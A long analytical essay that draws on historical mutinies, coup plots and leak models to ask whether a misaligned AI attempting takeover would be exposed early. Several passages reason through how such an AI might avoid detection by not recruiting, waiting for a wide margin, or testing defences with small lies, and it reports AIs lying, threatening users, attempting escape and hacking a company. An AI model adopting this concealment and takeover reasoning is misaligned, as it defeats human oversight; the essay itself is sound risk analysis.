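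Shipmates betrayed many other plots. In 1799 the captain of the *Hope* found out that at least 24 petty officers and skilled seamen were planning to take the ship to Madagascar and were still swearing in recruits one by one. Frykman (2013), in *Connections between Mutinies in European Navies*, describes a similar discovery on the Dutch ship *Utrecht* in 1798, where about thirty men were planning to murder nearly every officer.

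These plotters could become stronger only by telling more people about the plot. If each recruit had an independent 3 per cent chance of informing, a plot with 24 recruits would stay secret about 48 per cent of the time, and one with 60 recruits about 16 per cent. An AI that grew stronger without recruiting anyone would avoid this risk, so it might be better at waiting than they were.

Crews did find ways to make one another more reliable. Hechter and colleagues found protest letters or collective oaths in more than half of their cases. Sailors often signed the letters in a circle so that nobody's name came first, since the navy punished ringleaders most severely. A man could be hanged just for swearing an illegal oath, so once he had sworn one he had a reason to stay loyal to the plot.

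No source here gives the share of plots that were betrayed. Neale mentions many betrayals but doesn't count them, and *The Genesis of Rebellion* (Pfaff and Hechter, 2020) covers only mutinies that had gone beyond planning. Five successes and many betrayals would suggest that a large share of plots to seize ships were exposed, but plots that sailors quietly dropped may have left no trace.

### Warnings that captains missed or denied

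Court records can make a mutiny look more sudden than it was. The captain usually prosecuted the sailors before a court of fellow captains, and evidence of earlier complaints would have shown that he had failed to deal with them. The crew of the *Terrible* sent several deputations to their captain about bad bread before they mutinied. Neale found that the captain tried hard at the trial to establish that they had not protested.

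William Bligh had a similar motive after the mutiny on the *Bounty* in 1789. He wrote that if his men had had any grievances, he would have noticed signs of discontent. Pfaff and Hechter contrast this with testimony that he bullied and flogged his crew and kept them short of food and water. They add that rulers often know little about discontent because people are afraid to complain or think it pointless.

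Even when captains noticed discontent, it was a poor guide to who would act. In 1800 a drunken sailor on the *Monarch* told his shipmates that if they were of his mind, the ship would not be there. A court martial condemned him to death. Neale points out that he was in no position to launch a mutiny, since he was complaining that the others would do nothing. This is a problem for Shah's hope that small deceptions will alert people, because small signs of disloyalty were common on these ships and seizures were rare. A captain who saw such a sign still had little idea whether a seizure was coming.

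Harsh punishment may also have discouraged small protests without preventing large ones. The navy had begun to punish minor offences severely, and Neale found only one demonstration in the court records for 1799 and one riotous protest in those for 1800. Yet three of the five ships that crews took to the enemy went over in 1800 and 1801. Neale suggests that men who were too frightened to demonstrate may have seized ships instead. Frykman reports that plots to murder officers and hand over ships multiplied after the mutinies of 1797. The historian James Davey says that repression seems to have prompted more resistance (*James Davey on Tempest*, Aspects of History).

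Three ships are too few to establish that repression was the cause, and revolutionary politics was also spreading through the fleets at the time. The suggestion is still relevant to Shah's argument. People tell small lies and make small protests partly because they expect to survive being caught. If developers would retrain or replace a model at the first minor sign of misalignment, the model lacks that reason to take small risks.

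### Judging the right moment

To succeed on its first attempt, an AI has to know its own abilities and predict how people and other AIs would respond. Mutinous sailors often misjudged both their own abilities and others' responses, even though they risked hanging if they were wrong. Within weeks of the Spithead mutiny, crews at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, began their own. Pfaff and Hechter found that these crews differed widely in their commitment and that defections hastened the mutiny's collapse. The navy executed at least 26 men after the mutinies of that spring, according to Frykman.

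Plotters who chose their moment well could still fail. More Than Nelson recounts that some of the crew of the *Pique* tried to take the ship in 1797 while fog hid it from the rest of the fleet. They put the main petty officers in irons and headed for the quarterdeck. The captain chased down their leader, then walked into the crowd and pulled out the first man who blocked his way, and the rest fled. The mutineers had not allowed for the captain's nerve. Coup plotters often misjudge their chances too, since about half of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's data failed.

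An AI that can safely delay its attack could make up for poor judgement of its own strength by leaving a wide margin for error. Suppose it needs a strength of 100 to win, and its estimates of its strength are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 20. If it attacks as soon as its estimate reaches 100, it will be too weak half the time. If it waits until the estimate reaches 140, it will be too weak only when the estimate is more than two standard deviations too high, or about 2.3 per cent of the time.

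The margin helps less when there are many AIs, as titotal's simulation would suggest. If ten AIs make independent errors, the chance that at least one attacks too early is about 21 per cent. An AI also needs to know how unreliable its estimates are. If it doesn't realise that they are 40 too high on average, and it waits for an estimate of 140, it will again be too weak half the time.

A misaligned AI could better estimate its chances of winning by testing people's defences, for example by telling a small lie or trying a forbidden action to see whether anyone notices. But each test might expose it, and the people who caught it might strengthen their defences. If it avoids that risk, it has to guess how they would respond to a real attempt.

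## The view that warnings come but do not stop later attempts

People who catch an AI testing their defences may do too little to strengthen them. Some researchers think early failed attempts by AIs to take power are fairly likely, but doubt that these failures will give much protection. They think a failure may be ambiguous or feeble, and any alarm it causes may fade before a stronger AI makes its attempt. Germany had a similar warning in 1923, when Hitler's coup failed, but he still came to power a decade later.

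### How much caution a weak warning would bring

In the 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that people would probably get various weak warning shots, but he didn't expect the resulting moderate caution to change the overall situation much. Shah answered that a weak warning could make people much more cautious if they weren't already very cautious, and that a failed takeover would increase caution even more. Kokotajlo guessed that this was their main disagreement. Neither offered evidence about how institutions behave.

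Kokotajlo's "weak" category covers a very wide range, as Shah's forecasts show:

| Level of warning | One of Shah's examples | Shah's probability in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A robot hand only looks as if it is grasping a ball | Already happened |
| Minor damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing the user would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
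| Major damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" after hiding its plans from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Every row except the last counts as a weak warning. Kokotajlo's claim is easy to believe about the cleaning robot but much harder to believe about an AI that secretly blows up a building.

All these figures assume gradual progress and are conditional on nobody having solved the problem in practice by the time AIs capable of each level of damage are at work. Without that condition they would be lower, since developers might solve the problem first or there might never be one. Shah gave a failed takeover a 20 per cent chance, mainly because it seemed unlikely but he couldn't rule it out. If the condition for that figure had a 50 per cent chance of holding, and no AI would attempt a takeover otherwise, the overall chance would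 be 10 per cent. He left out attempts that other AIs thwart, because he thought people would have lost meaningful control by then.

Shah does not appear to have published new figures since. Events have arguably reached the third row, because OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

His general outlook has changed less. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, an account of a conversation from his student days, reports that he gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected AI to progress gradually and researchers to fix problems as they came up. He now leads Google DeepMind's work on alignment and safety. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview that the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he still expected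 people to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He granted that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, but he expected researchers to encounter the underlying difficulties early, such as overseeing a system whose arguments people struggle to follow. His optimism therefore depends less on a public scare than on researchers studying a problem before any AI exploits it.

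### Failures that people can explain away

An early version of one leading chatbot reportedly told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control. Misbehaviour that shows greater capability can also be ambiguous. *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the July hack as a misaligned AI going rogue, but acknowledges that the models were taking a hacking test with some safeguards turned off.

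*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the supplement says the world more or less shrugged. Each event was easy to dismiss because it happened rarely, in a contrived setting, and perhaps with the AI playing a role. The supplement argues that people will keep dismissing such events, because an AI partway to superintelligence won't cause a proportionate share of the destruction, and a slightly more competent escape attempt will seem like old news.

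People may also discount these events for reasons other than complacency. Shah has examined many reported cases of scheming in detail and thinks that most bear little resemblance to a competent AI pursuing an ambitious misaligned goal. He may well be right. But if experts can reasonably dismiss the early cases, they may find it hard to agree on when to start taking later ones seriously.

Even a warning that everyone accepts may not show developers what to fix. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and to change the design. The supplement argues that AI developers cannot yet trace and fix faults in this way, so they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that more attention may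 not solve the problem if it is difficult. It also predicts that warnings will become less frequent as AIs get better at strategy, whether or not developers have made them safer. A fall from ten incidents one year to two the next could therefore mean that developers had made the AIs safer or that the AIs had learned to hide their bad behaviour.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, lists what an event would need to produce an effective response. It must come early enough, make a sudden and strong impression, and surprise people. They must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic that a terrorist started with an AI's help would make a strong impression, but investigators might never establish that an AI was involved. Even if they did, governments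 might want better AI to defend against the next pandemic.

The post's examples of cyberattacks suggest that public attention depends more on disruption than on skill. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut down its pipeline, and the resulting shortages led the White House to get involved. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid are little remembered outside the security community. By the same logic, an AI could make a skilful attempt to gain power and alarm only specialists.

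The post concludes that there may never be a warning that prompts an adequate response. But the cases it analyses concern misuse by people and military applications. It leaves the case of an AI caught copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) for later work. Such an incident would be much easier to blame on AI, and harder to treat as an argument for building more of it. The analysis therefore supports Kokotajlo's doubts about weak warnings, but it doesn't show that people would also fail to respond adequately to a strong one.

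The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some evidence of how informed people might react to warnings. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Their estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 per cent after escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

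A forecast of catastrophe includes the forecaster's view of how society will respond, so a sceptic who expected governments to crack down after 100,000 deaths would have a good reason, other than inertia, not to raise the estimate much. The concerned group would have lowered their estimates, mostly because they thought such incidents would provoke a reaction that reduced the risk. So at least some of the people most worried about AI agree with Shah about very large warnings, even those that fall short of a failed takeover.

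### Whether the alarm lasts

Pessimists most often cite COVID-19 as a precedent. The pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds that society has done surprisingly little to prepare for another one through measures such as stockpiling protective equipment or cleaning the air in buildings. The book supplement adds that research to make viruses more lethal or more infectious was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, and that the issue may have become harder to address because it is now more political. In AI policy, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes official interest in a clampdown that met industry-aligned pushback within about two months.

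titotal's precedents point the other way. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for two decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite what titotal considers a surprisingly low death toll. Strong, lasting responses are clearly possible, although they can miss their target. The supplement points out that the United States also responded to 11 September by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

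titotal also considered whether a failed attack might make people complacent. The rash AI that attacks first would presumably be bad at attacking too, so people might laugh at it and conclude that there was no threat. titotal thought this would matter only if there were few rogue AIs. If a slightly stronger attack followed, and then a stronger one still, people would surely notice the pattern.

This reply depends on how quickly the attacks come. Suppose each failed attack adds 10 points of public caution, and half of the total fades every year. With an attack every four months, caution eventually peaks at almost 50 points after each one. With an attack every five years, it barely exceeds 10. If each attack instead adds half as much caution as the one before, because people have grown used to the news, the total can never pass 20 points, even if none of it fades. titotal expects one attack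 to trigger others because the remaining AIs would fear a crackdown, and attacks that came close together would be harder to forget.

Lasting alarm might still fail to change what developers do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both sides. In a simplified version, two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if they deploy first. A safe deployment earns the winner 100 and the loser nothing, and each loses *D* in a disaster. Going first is worth 90 − 0.1*D*, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.1*D*. The advantage of going first is 90 whatever the value of *D*, so a warning that makes disaster look ten times worse does not change it.

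A warning can even speed up the race. If a developer thinks its own chance of causing a disaster is 5 per cent and its rival's is 15, the advantage of going first is 95 + 0.1*D*, which grows as disaster looks worse. The paper concludes that a warning will help only if it changes the payoffs, for example by prompting governments to impose liability. In the simplified version, though, somebody always deploys. If the developers could agree to stop, and governments could enforce the agreement, a larger *D* would make it more attractive to both developers.

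### Preparing a response in advance

In 2026, *Preparing for a warning shot* used the same uncertainty to argue for preparation. The post doesn't claim that warnings are likely, but describes them as more plausible than early writers on AI safety thought, partly because a model can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. If the response to a warning could easily go well or badly, work done beforehand could make a large difference. People who decide in advance how they would respond to an event are also less prone to panic and motivated reasoning when it happens.

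Much of this work has not been done. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident requires international coordination, and proposed some. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. According to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, California, New York and the European Union require developers to report incidents, but no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

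Companies' advance promises may not be enough. Shah points out that a company can abandon a commitment it made in a blog post, and that Anthropic softened the wording of its safety policy in later versions. He approved of the softening because the best safety measures change as research advances, and he would rather see outside evaluators with good access to the companies. A plan for responding to a warning shot probably needs someone outside the company to enforce it.

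*Preparing for a warning shot* acknowledges that preparation may also lead people to exaggerate weak signals, especially if they believe the risk is high enough to justify overstatement. One commenter thought the AI safety community could make only so many alarming claims before people stopped listening. Suppose 2 incidents in 100 are dangerous. If researchers raise the alarm about both of them and 10 harmless ones, only one alarm in six is real, compared with two in three if they include just one harmless incident. Governments that invent coup plots create a similar problem, because outsiders learn to doubt the real ones.

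*Warning shots*, another 2026 post, argues that politicians may act before a catastrophe, because AI threatens their own lives and because governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. A commenter replied that most people change their minds about such dangers only after a visceral experience, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough. If either is right, explaining the danger beforehand could make even a minor incident more useful as a warning, because people would recognise what it meant.

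### Where the three views part

The three views differ on how often people expose plots, when plotters move and what a failure changes:

| | Weak plotters move too soon | Capable plotters wait | Warnings do not stop later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People catch some misaligned AI before one can win | People catch clumsy AIs and miss capable ones | People catch many AIs, but often dispute what they have found |
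| Timing | Overconfidence or fear of replacement brings early attempts | A capable AI moves when it expects to win | Some AIs move early, and stronger ones follow |
| Effect of failure | People correct the problem or stop development | Clumsy failures reveal little about capable AIs | Caution rises too little or fades too soon |

They also differ on how closely AIs resemble human plotters. The hopeful view depends on AIs tending to misjudge their chances as people do, whereas the treacherous turn depends on AIs being better than people at keeping secrets and waiting. The third view depends more on whether developers and governments respond to an AI's failed attempt as rulers respond to a failed coup. A ruler can imprison the officers who led the coup, and developers can delete the model that made the attempt, but the developers may already be training a more capable one by similar methods.

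## How many known plots were stopped before they began

All three views of AI depend partly on how often people catch conspirators before they act. Some lists of coups include plots that never became open attempts, so they seem useful for estimating this. The Cline Center's list is the largest, and its February 2026 version covers the whole world since 1945. Patrick McGowan's *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) counts events in the 48 states of sub-Saharan Africa, and his later *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* counts them in the 16 states of West Africa.

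| List | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots stopped before launch | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center, world, 1945 to early 2026 | 472 (41%) | 408 (35%) | 281 (24%) | 1,161 |
| McGowan, sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 80 (24%) | 108 (33%) | 139 (43%) | 327 |
| McGowan, West Africa, 1955–2004 | 44 (26%) | 43 (25%) | at least 82 (49%) | at least 169 |

Plots that were never launched therefore make up between a quarter and a half of known events. The two African rows overlap because many of the events in the larger count took place in West Africa. Subtracting the West African row leaves about 57 plots among 158 events for the rest of sub-Saharan Africa, or 36 per cent. These figures are approximate because the West African count covers three more years.

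### Why the shares differ

Part of the spread comes from different rules about who can carry out a coup. McGowan counted events in which soldiers, security forces or police took part, and *African Coup Events Data, 1986-1990* (Wang 1997) adopted the same rule. The Cline Center also includes auto-coups and coups by other groups, such as rebels. A ruler who stages an auto-coup usually controls the police who might otherwise uncover the plan, so including auto-coups probably adds more successes than exposed plots to the list.

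The lists also drew on different sources. The Cline Center began by merging earlier collections, and in 2020 it added the events in Powell and Thyne's data, which exclude plots and so would have lowered the share of plots in its list. McGowan relied more on specialists, who follow a region closely and are more likely to hear of an arrest in a barracks. *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers, 2023) reports that McGowan's sources included earlier lists that covered only Africa, one of which drew on the periodical *African Research Bulletin*.

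The Cline Center also requires at least two sources for every event, which excludes a plot described only in one general's memoirs. Any successful coup easily meets this standard, because many newspapers report a change of ruler.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a plot or an attempt. In 2024 the Cline Center reclassified events in Brazil in December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. In Jordan in March 1961, the authorities stopped a general's plot just as units began to mobilise, which another researcher might reasonably call a failed attempt.

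It is also possible that African conspirators really were caught more often than others, or that they plotted more often without acting. The totals cannot separate these possibilities from the effects of rules and sources, but two versions of the same list show how much the sources alone can change the figures. Version 2.1.3 of the Cline Center's list covered events through the end of 2023 and contained exactly 1,000 of them.

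| | Version 2.1.3 | Version 2.2.2 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 443 | 472 | +29 (7%) |
| Failed attempts | 352 | 408 | +56 (16%) |
| Conspiracies | 205 | 281 | +76 (37%) |
| All events | 1,000 | 1,161 | +161 (16%) |

In two years the number of known conspiracies grew by more than a third, and their share of all events rose from 20.5 to 24.2 per cent. Less than half of the growth came from adding later years. According to the Cline Center's record of changes, 48 of the new events came from its annual reviews, 47 from checking Colpus, a coup dataset published in 2021, and 66 from rechecking events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded.

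Most of the 167 events that Powell and Thyne rejected because nobody openly challenged the ruler were plots or rumours. The Cline Center does not break its additions down by both source and type, so we can't tell how many of its 76 extra conspiracies came from those discards. But at least 70 per cent of all its additions came from rechecking other people's lists, and it would be surprising if a third search found nothing.

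### Plots that never reached the lists

Marshall and Marshall trust their list's coverage of plots least, and the way they built the list helps explain why. They began with *Keesing's*, a digest of world news, and checked the result against several other collections, most of which record changes of leader or regime. Those checks would catch a successful coup that *Keesing's* had missed, but they are likely to miss a foiled plot, which changes neither. Both of their categories of plot also consist of what government officials reported or alleged, so a plot that officials kept quiet about is unlikely to be on the list.

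Ben Hammou and colleagues tried to find out how much is missing. They searched for every event between 1949 and 1968 in Syria, which had many coups, and in Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which supposedly had few or none. Before consulting any existing coup dataset, they read newspapers in English and Arabic, regional histories, politicians' memoirs, and declassified British and American documents.

| Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, 1949–68 | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots and rumours | Plots as a share |
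|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center, at the time of the study | 11 | 6 | 6 | 26% |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 40 | 65% |

The Cline Center's share of plots for these countries was close to its current worldwide figure of 24 per cent. A more thorough search of the same countries and years raised the share to 65 per cent, higher than McGowan's figure for West Africa.

Ben Hammou and colleagues marked 33 of their events as absent from all the earlier datasets (13 in Syria, 10 in Jordan and 10 in Saudi Arabia). The right number is probably 32, because they also say that Powell and Thyne had included one of the 33, a failed Syrian coup of August 1968. Thirty-one of the 33 were plots or rumours, and the other two were failed attempts. *The New York Times* and *Keesing's*, the sources coup researchers most often rely on, had reported only six of the 33 between them.

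Some of the missing plots were serious. In May 1955 the Saudi authorities uncovered a plan by Egyptian-trained officers to kill several members of the royal family and set up a republic. They tried and executed the officers, but neither of those two publications mentioned the plot. In Jordan, the government uncovered at least four plots by nationalist officers in 1963, but *The New York Times* reported only one.

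The gaps persist partly because researchers usually start a new dataset from the old ones, so several lists may agree only because they draw on the same earlier list. Powell and Thyne tried to test for this kind of bias by checking whether events on earlier lists were harder to verify in some regions than in others, and found little difference. Ben Hammou and colleagues, who include Powell, reply that the test cannot work if the earlier researchers used the same newspapers, since they would all have missed the same events.

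Three authoritarian states in one region, during two unusually turbulent decades, are a weak basis for estimating how many plots are missing worldwide. Ben Hammou and colleagues suspect that coverage may be worse elsewhere, because these countries mattered a lot to Western governments and readers at the time. On the other hand, they accepted some rumours, and probably some events that would fail the Cline Center's two-source rule. Their evidence that lists of plots are incomplete is much stronger than their evidence of how many plots are missing.

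### Why none of these figures is the exposure rate

The Cline Center's 24 per cent does not measure the chance that a plot will be discovered before launch, because its denominator leaves out plots that were neither discovered nor launched, and these are mostly lost from the record. The numerator seems right, since the Cline Center counts a conspiracy only if somebody discovered and disrupted it during the planning. Launched coups can be counted in the denominator because, as Ben Hammou and colleagues note, nearly all of them began as plots.

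We know about one of them because a conspirator, Ali Abu Nuwar, described it in memoirs published in 1990. After the assassination of King Abdullah of Jordan in July 1951, a group of officers around Abu Nuwar planned to fetch Prince Talal from Switzerland, overthrow the government and put him on the throne. Talal became king without their help, so they had no need to act. Most officers who discuss a coup and then decide against it have good reason not to write about it.

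Suppose there were also 1,000 abandoned plots after 1945 that are not on the Cline Center's list. The number of exposed plots would stay at 281, but the total would rise from 1,161 to 2,161, so the exposure rate would fall from 24 to 13 per cent. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but it amounts to about one abandoned plot a month worldwide, which does not seem too high.

The true rate would also be lower if governments invented some of the recorded plots. In 1979 Saddam Hussein used allegations of a plot to purge his rivals in Iraq's ruling party. Turkish courts convicted more than 300 officers over the alleged Sledgehammer plot, and observers now see the case as part of the ruling party's effort to weaken the army. If 100 of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies never existed, the rate would be 181 out of 1,061, or 17 per cent.

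Plots that rulers discovered and hushed up have the opposite effect. In 1950 an assassin killed Colonel Mohammed Nasir in Syria. A politician's memoirs and British Foreign Office documents suggest that Colonel Adib al-Shishakli ordered the killing after learning that Nasir was plotting against him with Iraqi help. A newspaper reader at the time would have seen only a murder. Cases like this should be counted among the stopped plots as well as in the total.

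Ben Hammou and colleagues found 40 plots, while the Cline Center had only six for the same cases. If the Cline Center missed exposed plots at the same rate everywhere, there would be about 1,873 of them rather than 281, and the exposure rate would be 68 per cent. That rate is almost certainly too high, because the 40 plots include rumours and plans that the plotters themselves dropped, such as Abu Nuwar's.

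| Assumption about the Cline Center's list | Exposed plots | All plots | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 281 | 1,161 | 24% |
| 1,000 more plots dissolved unseen | 281 | 2,161 | 13% |
| 100 of the conspiracies were invented | 181 | 1,061 | 17% |
| Exposed plots are missing as in the three Middle Eastern states | 1,873 | 2,753 | 68% |
| The same, and 1,000 more plots dissolved unseen | 1,873 | 3,753 | 50% |

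These assumptions are crude but not absurd, and they give estimates from 13 to 68 per cent. The failed attempts may also include plots that were exposed first. If the police discover a plot and the conspirators rush to launch it before they can be arrested, a dataset will record a failed attempt. The share of conspiracies in a list of coups is therefore not enough to show whether plotters, or misaligned AIs, usually give themselves away.

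### Rebels who failed before anyone recorded them

Research on civil war has the same problem. To include the failures, the political scientist Janet Lewis set out in *How Insurgency Begins* to identify every rebel group that formed in Uganda after 1986, when the present ruler took power. She found 16. Four became a real threat to the government, among them the Lord's Resistance Army, which fought for two decades. The other 12 never held a base on Ugandan territory for more than a month or two before the army destroyed them or drove them over the border.

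The standard datasets leave out most of these groups. The widely used Correlates of War includes only the Lord's Resistance Army for this period, and dates that conflict to 1993, although the group formed in 1988. A more detailed dataset from researchers in Uppsala and Oslo includes seven of the 16. The major datasets include a group only after the news media have recorded a certain number of deaths, typically 25 in a year, and most of the failed groups did not last long enough to kill or lose that many people.

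This greatly changes the apparent odds that a rebel group will become viable. Four of the 16 groups did, or 25 per cent. If the seven groups in the more detailed dataset include all four, somebody using it would put the figure at 57 per cent. Somebody using the Correlates of War would find only one group, which did become a threat, and might conclude that all rebel groups in Uganda do.

Uganda does not seem exceptional. Lewis also gathered data on 83 armed groups active in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Haakon Gjerløw reports in a review of the book that only 32 per cent of them appear in the Uppsala and Oslo data. Lewis found that 147 of 189 recent quantitative articles on civil conflict in leading journals relied on that dataset or on others with similar gaps.

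Lewis's figures cannot be applied to coups because they describe rebels in the countryside rather than officers in a capital. But failed coup plots can go unrecorded in the same way as failed rebel groups. Villagers often knew who a new group's members were and where they had last been seen, and a few informers could be enough to end it. The government therefore sometimes learned of a group in time to stop it, and researchers never heard of it. These cases are closer to the hushed-up plots in Syria and Saudi Arabia than to Abu Nuwar's.

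Lewis also points out that where the state has good sources of information in the villages, people who might start a rebellion expect to be caught, and most of them never try. A country may therefore have few exposed plots because its government deters most of them or because it fails to detect them.

### Whether successful coups had a forerunner

No study appears to have measured the prior-warning rate, the share of successful seizures that followed an exposed plot or a failed attempt in the same state. Ben Hammou and colleagues come closest, remarking in a footnote that rumours often precede coups. They give no figure, and a rumour of an imminent coup is different from an earlier plot that failed.

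Somebody could calculate the rate from the *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset*, which gives the country, date and type of every event. The missing plots would make the result too low, and Syria shows by how much. Ben Hammou and colleagues list 12 successful Syrian coups between 1949 and 1968, along with the dates of the plots and failed attempts. A researcher could use those dates to count how many of the 12 followed a plot or failed attempt within one year or within two, and how often an ordinary day in that period did.

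| How far back one looks | Coups with a forerunner that earlier datasets included | Coups with any known forerunner | Share of all days with any known forerunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 62% |
| Two years | 7 of 12 (58%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 87% |

The calculation treats every plot as exposed at the time, which is too favourable. It also assumes that a plot dated only to December 1949 came before the coup of 14 December.

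Using the fuller list raises the two-year figure from 58 to 83 per cent, so an analyst who relied on the earlier datasets would have thought that Syrian coups came without warning much more often than they did. But the higher figure gives little reason to treat a plot as a warning, because 87 per cent of all days in the period also came within two years after a plot or failed attempt, as the last column shows, compared with ten of the 12 coups. Twelve coups are too few to rule out a modest connection. In this sample, though, a Syrian president who had recently uncovered a plot was in no more danger than usual, because there had nearly always been a recent plot.

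The same thing probably happens in other countries with many coups. McGowan found that successes, failures and plots tend to go together, and that 14 of the 16 West African states had experienced repeated military interventions. Each state can have only one first successful coup, so at least 28 of the 44 successes in West Africa happened in a country that had already had one. A prior-warning rate for the whole region would therefore mostly describe governments that already had good reason to expect a coup.

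A country's first successful coup is more relevant to AI than later ones, but the three Middle Eastern countries provide very little evidence about first successes. Syria's came on 30 March 1949, three months into the period that Ben Hammou and colleagues searched, so their list would miss any plots before that period. Jordan had 12 plots or rumours and two failed attempts, but no successful coup.

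In the remaining case, Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Faisal forced King Saud from power in 1964. Ben Hammou and colleagues treat this as a potential coup, and they found six earlier plots and one possible failed attempt, a captain's effort to bomb the royal camp in 1951. Earlier datasets included none of these seven events, so they gave no sign of the 13 years of warnings before Faisal's move. The king had taken at least one of the warnings seriously. After a plot by air force officers in 1962, he grounded the entire air force and had the batteries removed from his guards' tanks. But Faisal did not need those aircraft or tanks to threaten him. The plots may even have helped Faisal, since Ben Hammou and colleagues connect Saud's removal with the threat that they posed to the royal family.

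## Why plotters move when they do

Every plotter has to decide how long to wait. Waiting allows time to recruit and prepare, but each new recruit may betray the plot, and each extra week gives the police another chance to find it. The Saudi authorities uncovered the officers' plot of 1955 before anyone could act on it, whereas Faisal moved against the king in 1964, when he was strong enough to win. Plotters' timing affects how many plots are discovered early, how many are attempted and fail, and how many succeed.

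### Tell few people, and tell them late

In the early sixteenth century, the Florentine official and political writer Niccolò Machiavelli included a chapter on plots, *Of Conspiracies*, in his *Discourses on Livy*. He wrote that many people plan conspiracies but few succeed, and that plotters face the greatest danger before they act.

Machiavelli says rulers find out about plots through disclosure or conjecture. Disclosure may be treacherous or merely careless. Treachery is hard to prevent because plotters recruit discontented people, who can reveal the plot to the ruler in exchange for whatever they lacked. People can also guess at a plot from the plotters' behavior, without anyone telling them about it. The day before Scaevinus was to kill the emperor Nero, he made his will, freed his slaves, and told his freedman Milichus to sharpen a rusty dagger and prepare bandages. Milichus guessed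 what he was planning and reported him.

Machiavelli thought discovery was practically certain once more than three or four people knew of a plot, but he admitted exceptions, such as the Pazzi family's plot against the Medici brothers, who dominated Florence. More than fifty people knew of it, and it stayed secret until the plotters struck. It failed after a last-minute change of place. The plotters had meant to kill the brothers at a banquet, but switched to the cathedral when they learned that one of them would not attend. One of the chosen killers refused to commit murder in a church, and his replacements bungled it.

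Machiavelli's main advice to plotters was to tell accomplices only when it was time to act, so that nobody had time to inform on the plot. When a Persian nobleman told six others that an impostor held the throne, some of them asked for time to think. Darius, one of the six, said they must go at once or he would denounce them all. They went and succeeded. If a plotter had to confide in someone earlier, Machiavelli advised him to choose one person and put nothing in writing, since he could always deny one man's word.

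Machiavelli claimed that everyone who had followed this advice had succeeded. But he had only a handful of stories, and historians had more reason to record a sudden plot that killed a tyrant than one that came to nothing. The advice also suits assassinations better than coups, because a few people can carry out an assassination in an afternoon, while a coup usually needs troops.

Some of the plotters Machiavelli describes acquired troops without having to trust anyone. Pandolfo Petrucci of Siena accepted command of the public guard, a routine post that others had turned down, and it eventually made him ruler. Machiavelli thought republics were especially slow to notice such people, and that they had stopped few or none of the plots against them while the plots were still at an early stage.

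### How fast secrets leak

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gave a formula for the risk of a leak, to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose each of *N* conspirators has a small probability *p* of giving the secret away in a year. The group's leak rate is then φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ per year, and the chance that the secret is out by year *t* is 1 − exp(−φ*t*). The risk therefore rises with both the number of conspirators and the time that passes.

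To estimate *p*, Grimes used three exposed secrets: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (kept by up to 30,000 people for six years), the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated (kept by 6,700 people for 25 years), and unsound forensic work at the FBI (kept by 500 people for six years). He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave a *p* of about 4 in a million for the first two and 245 in a million for the third.

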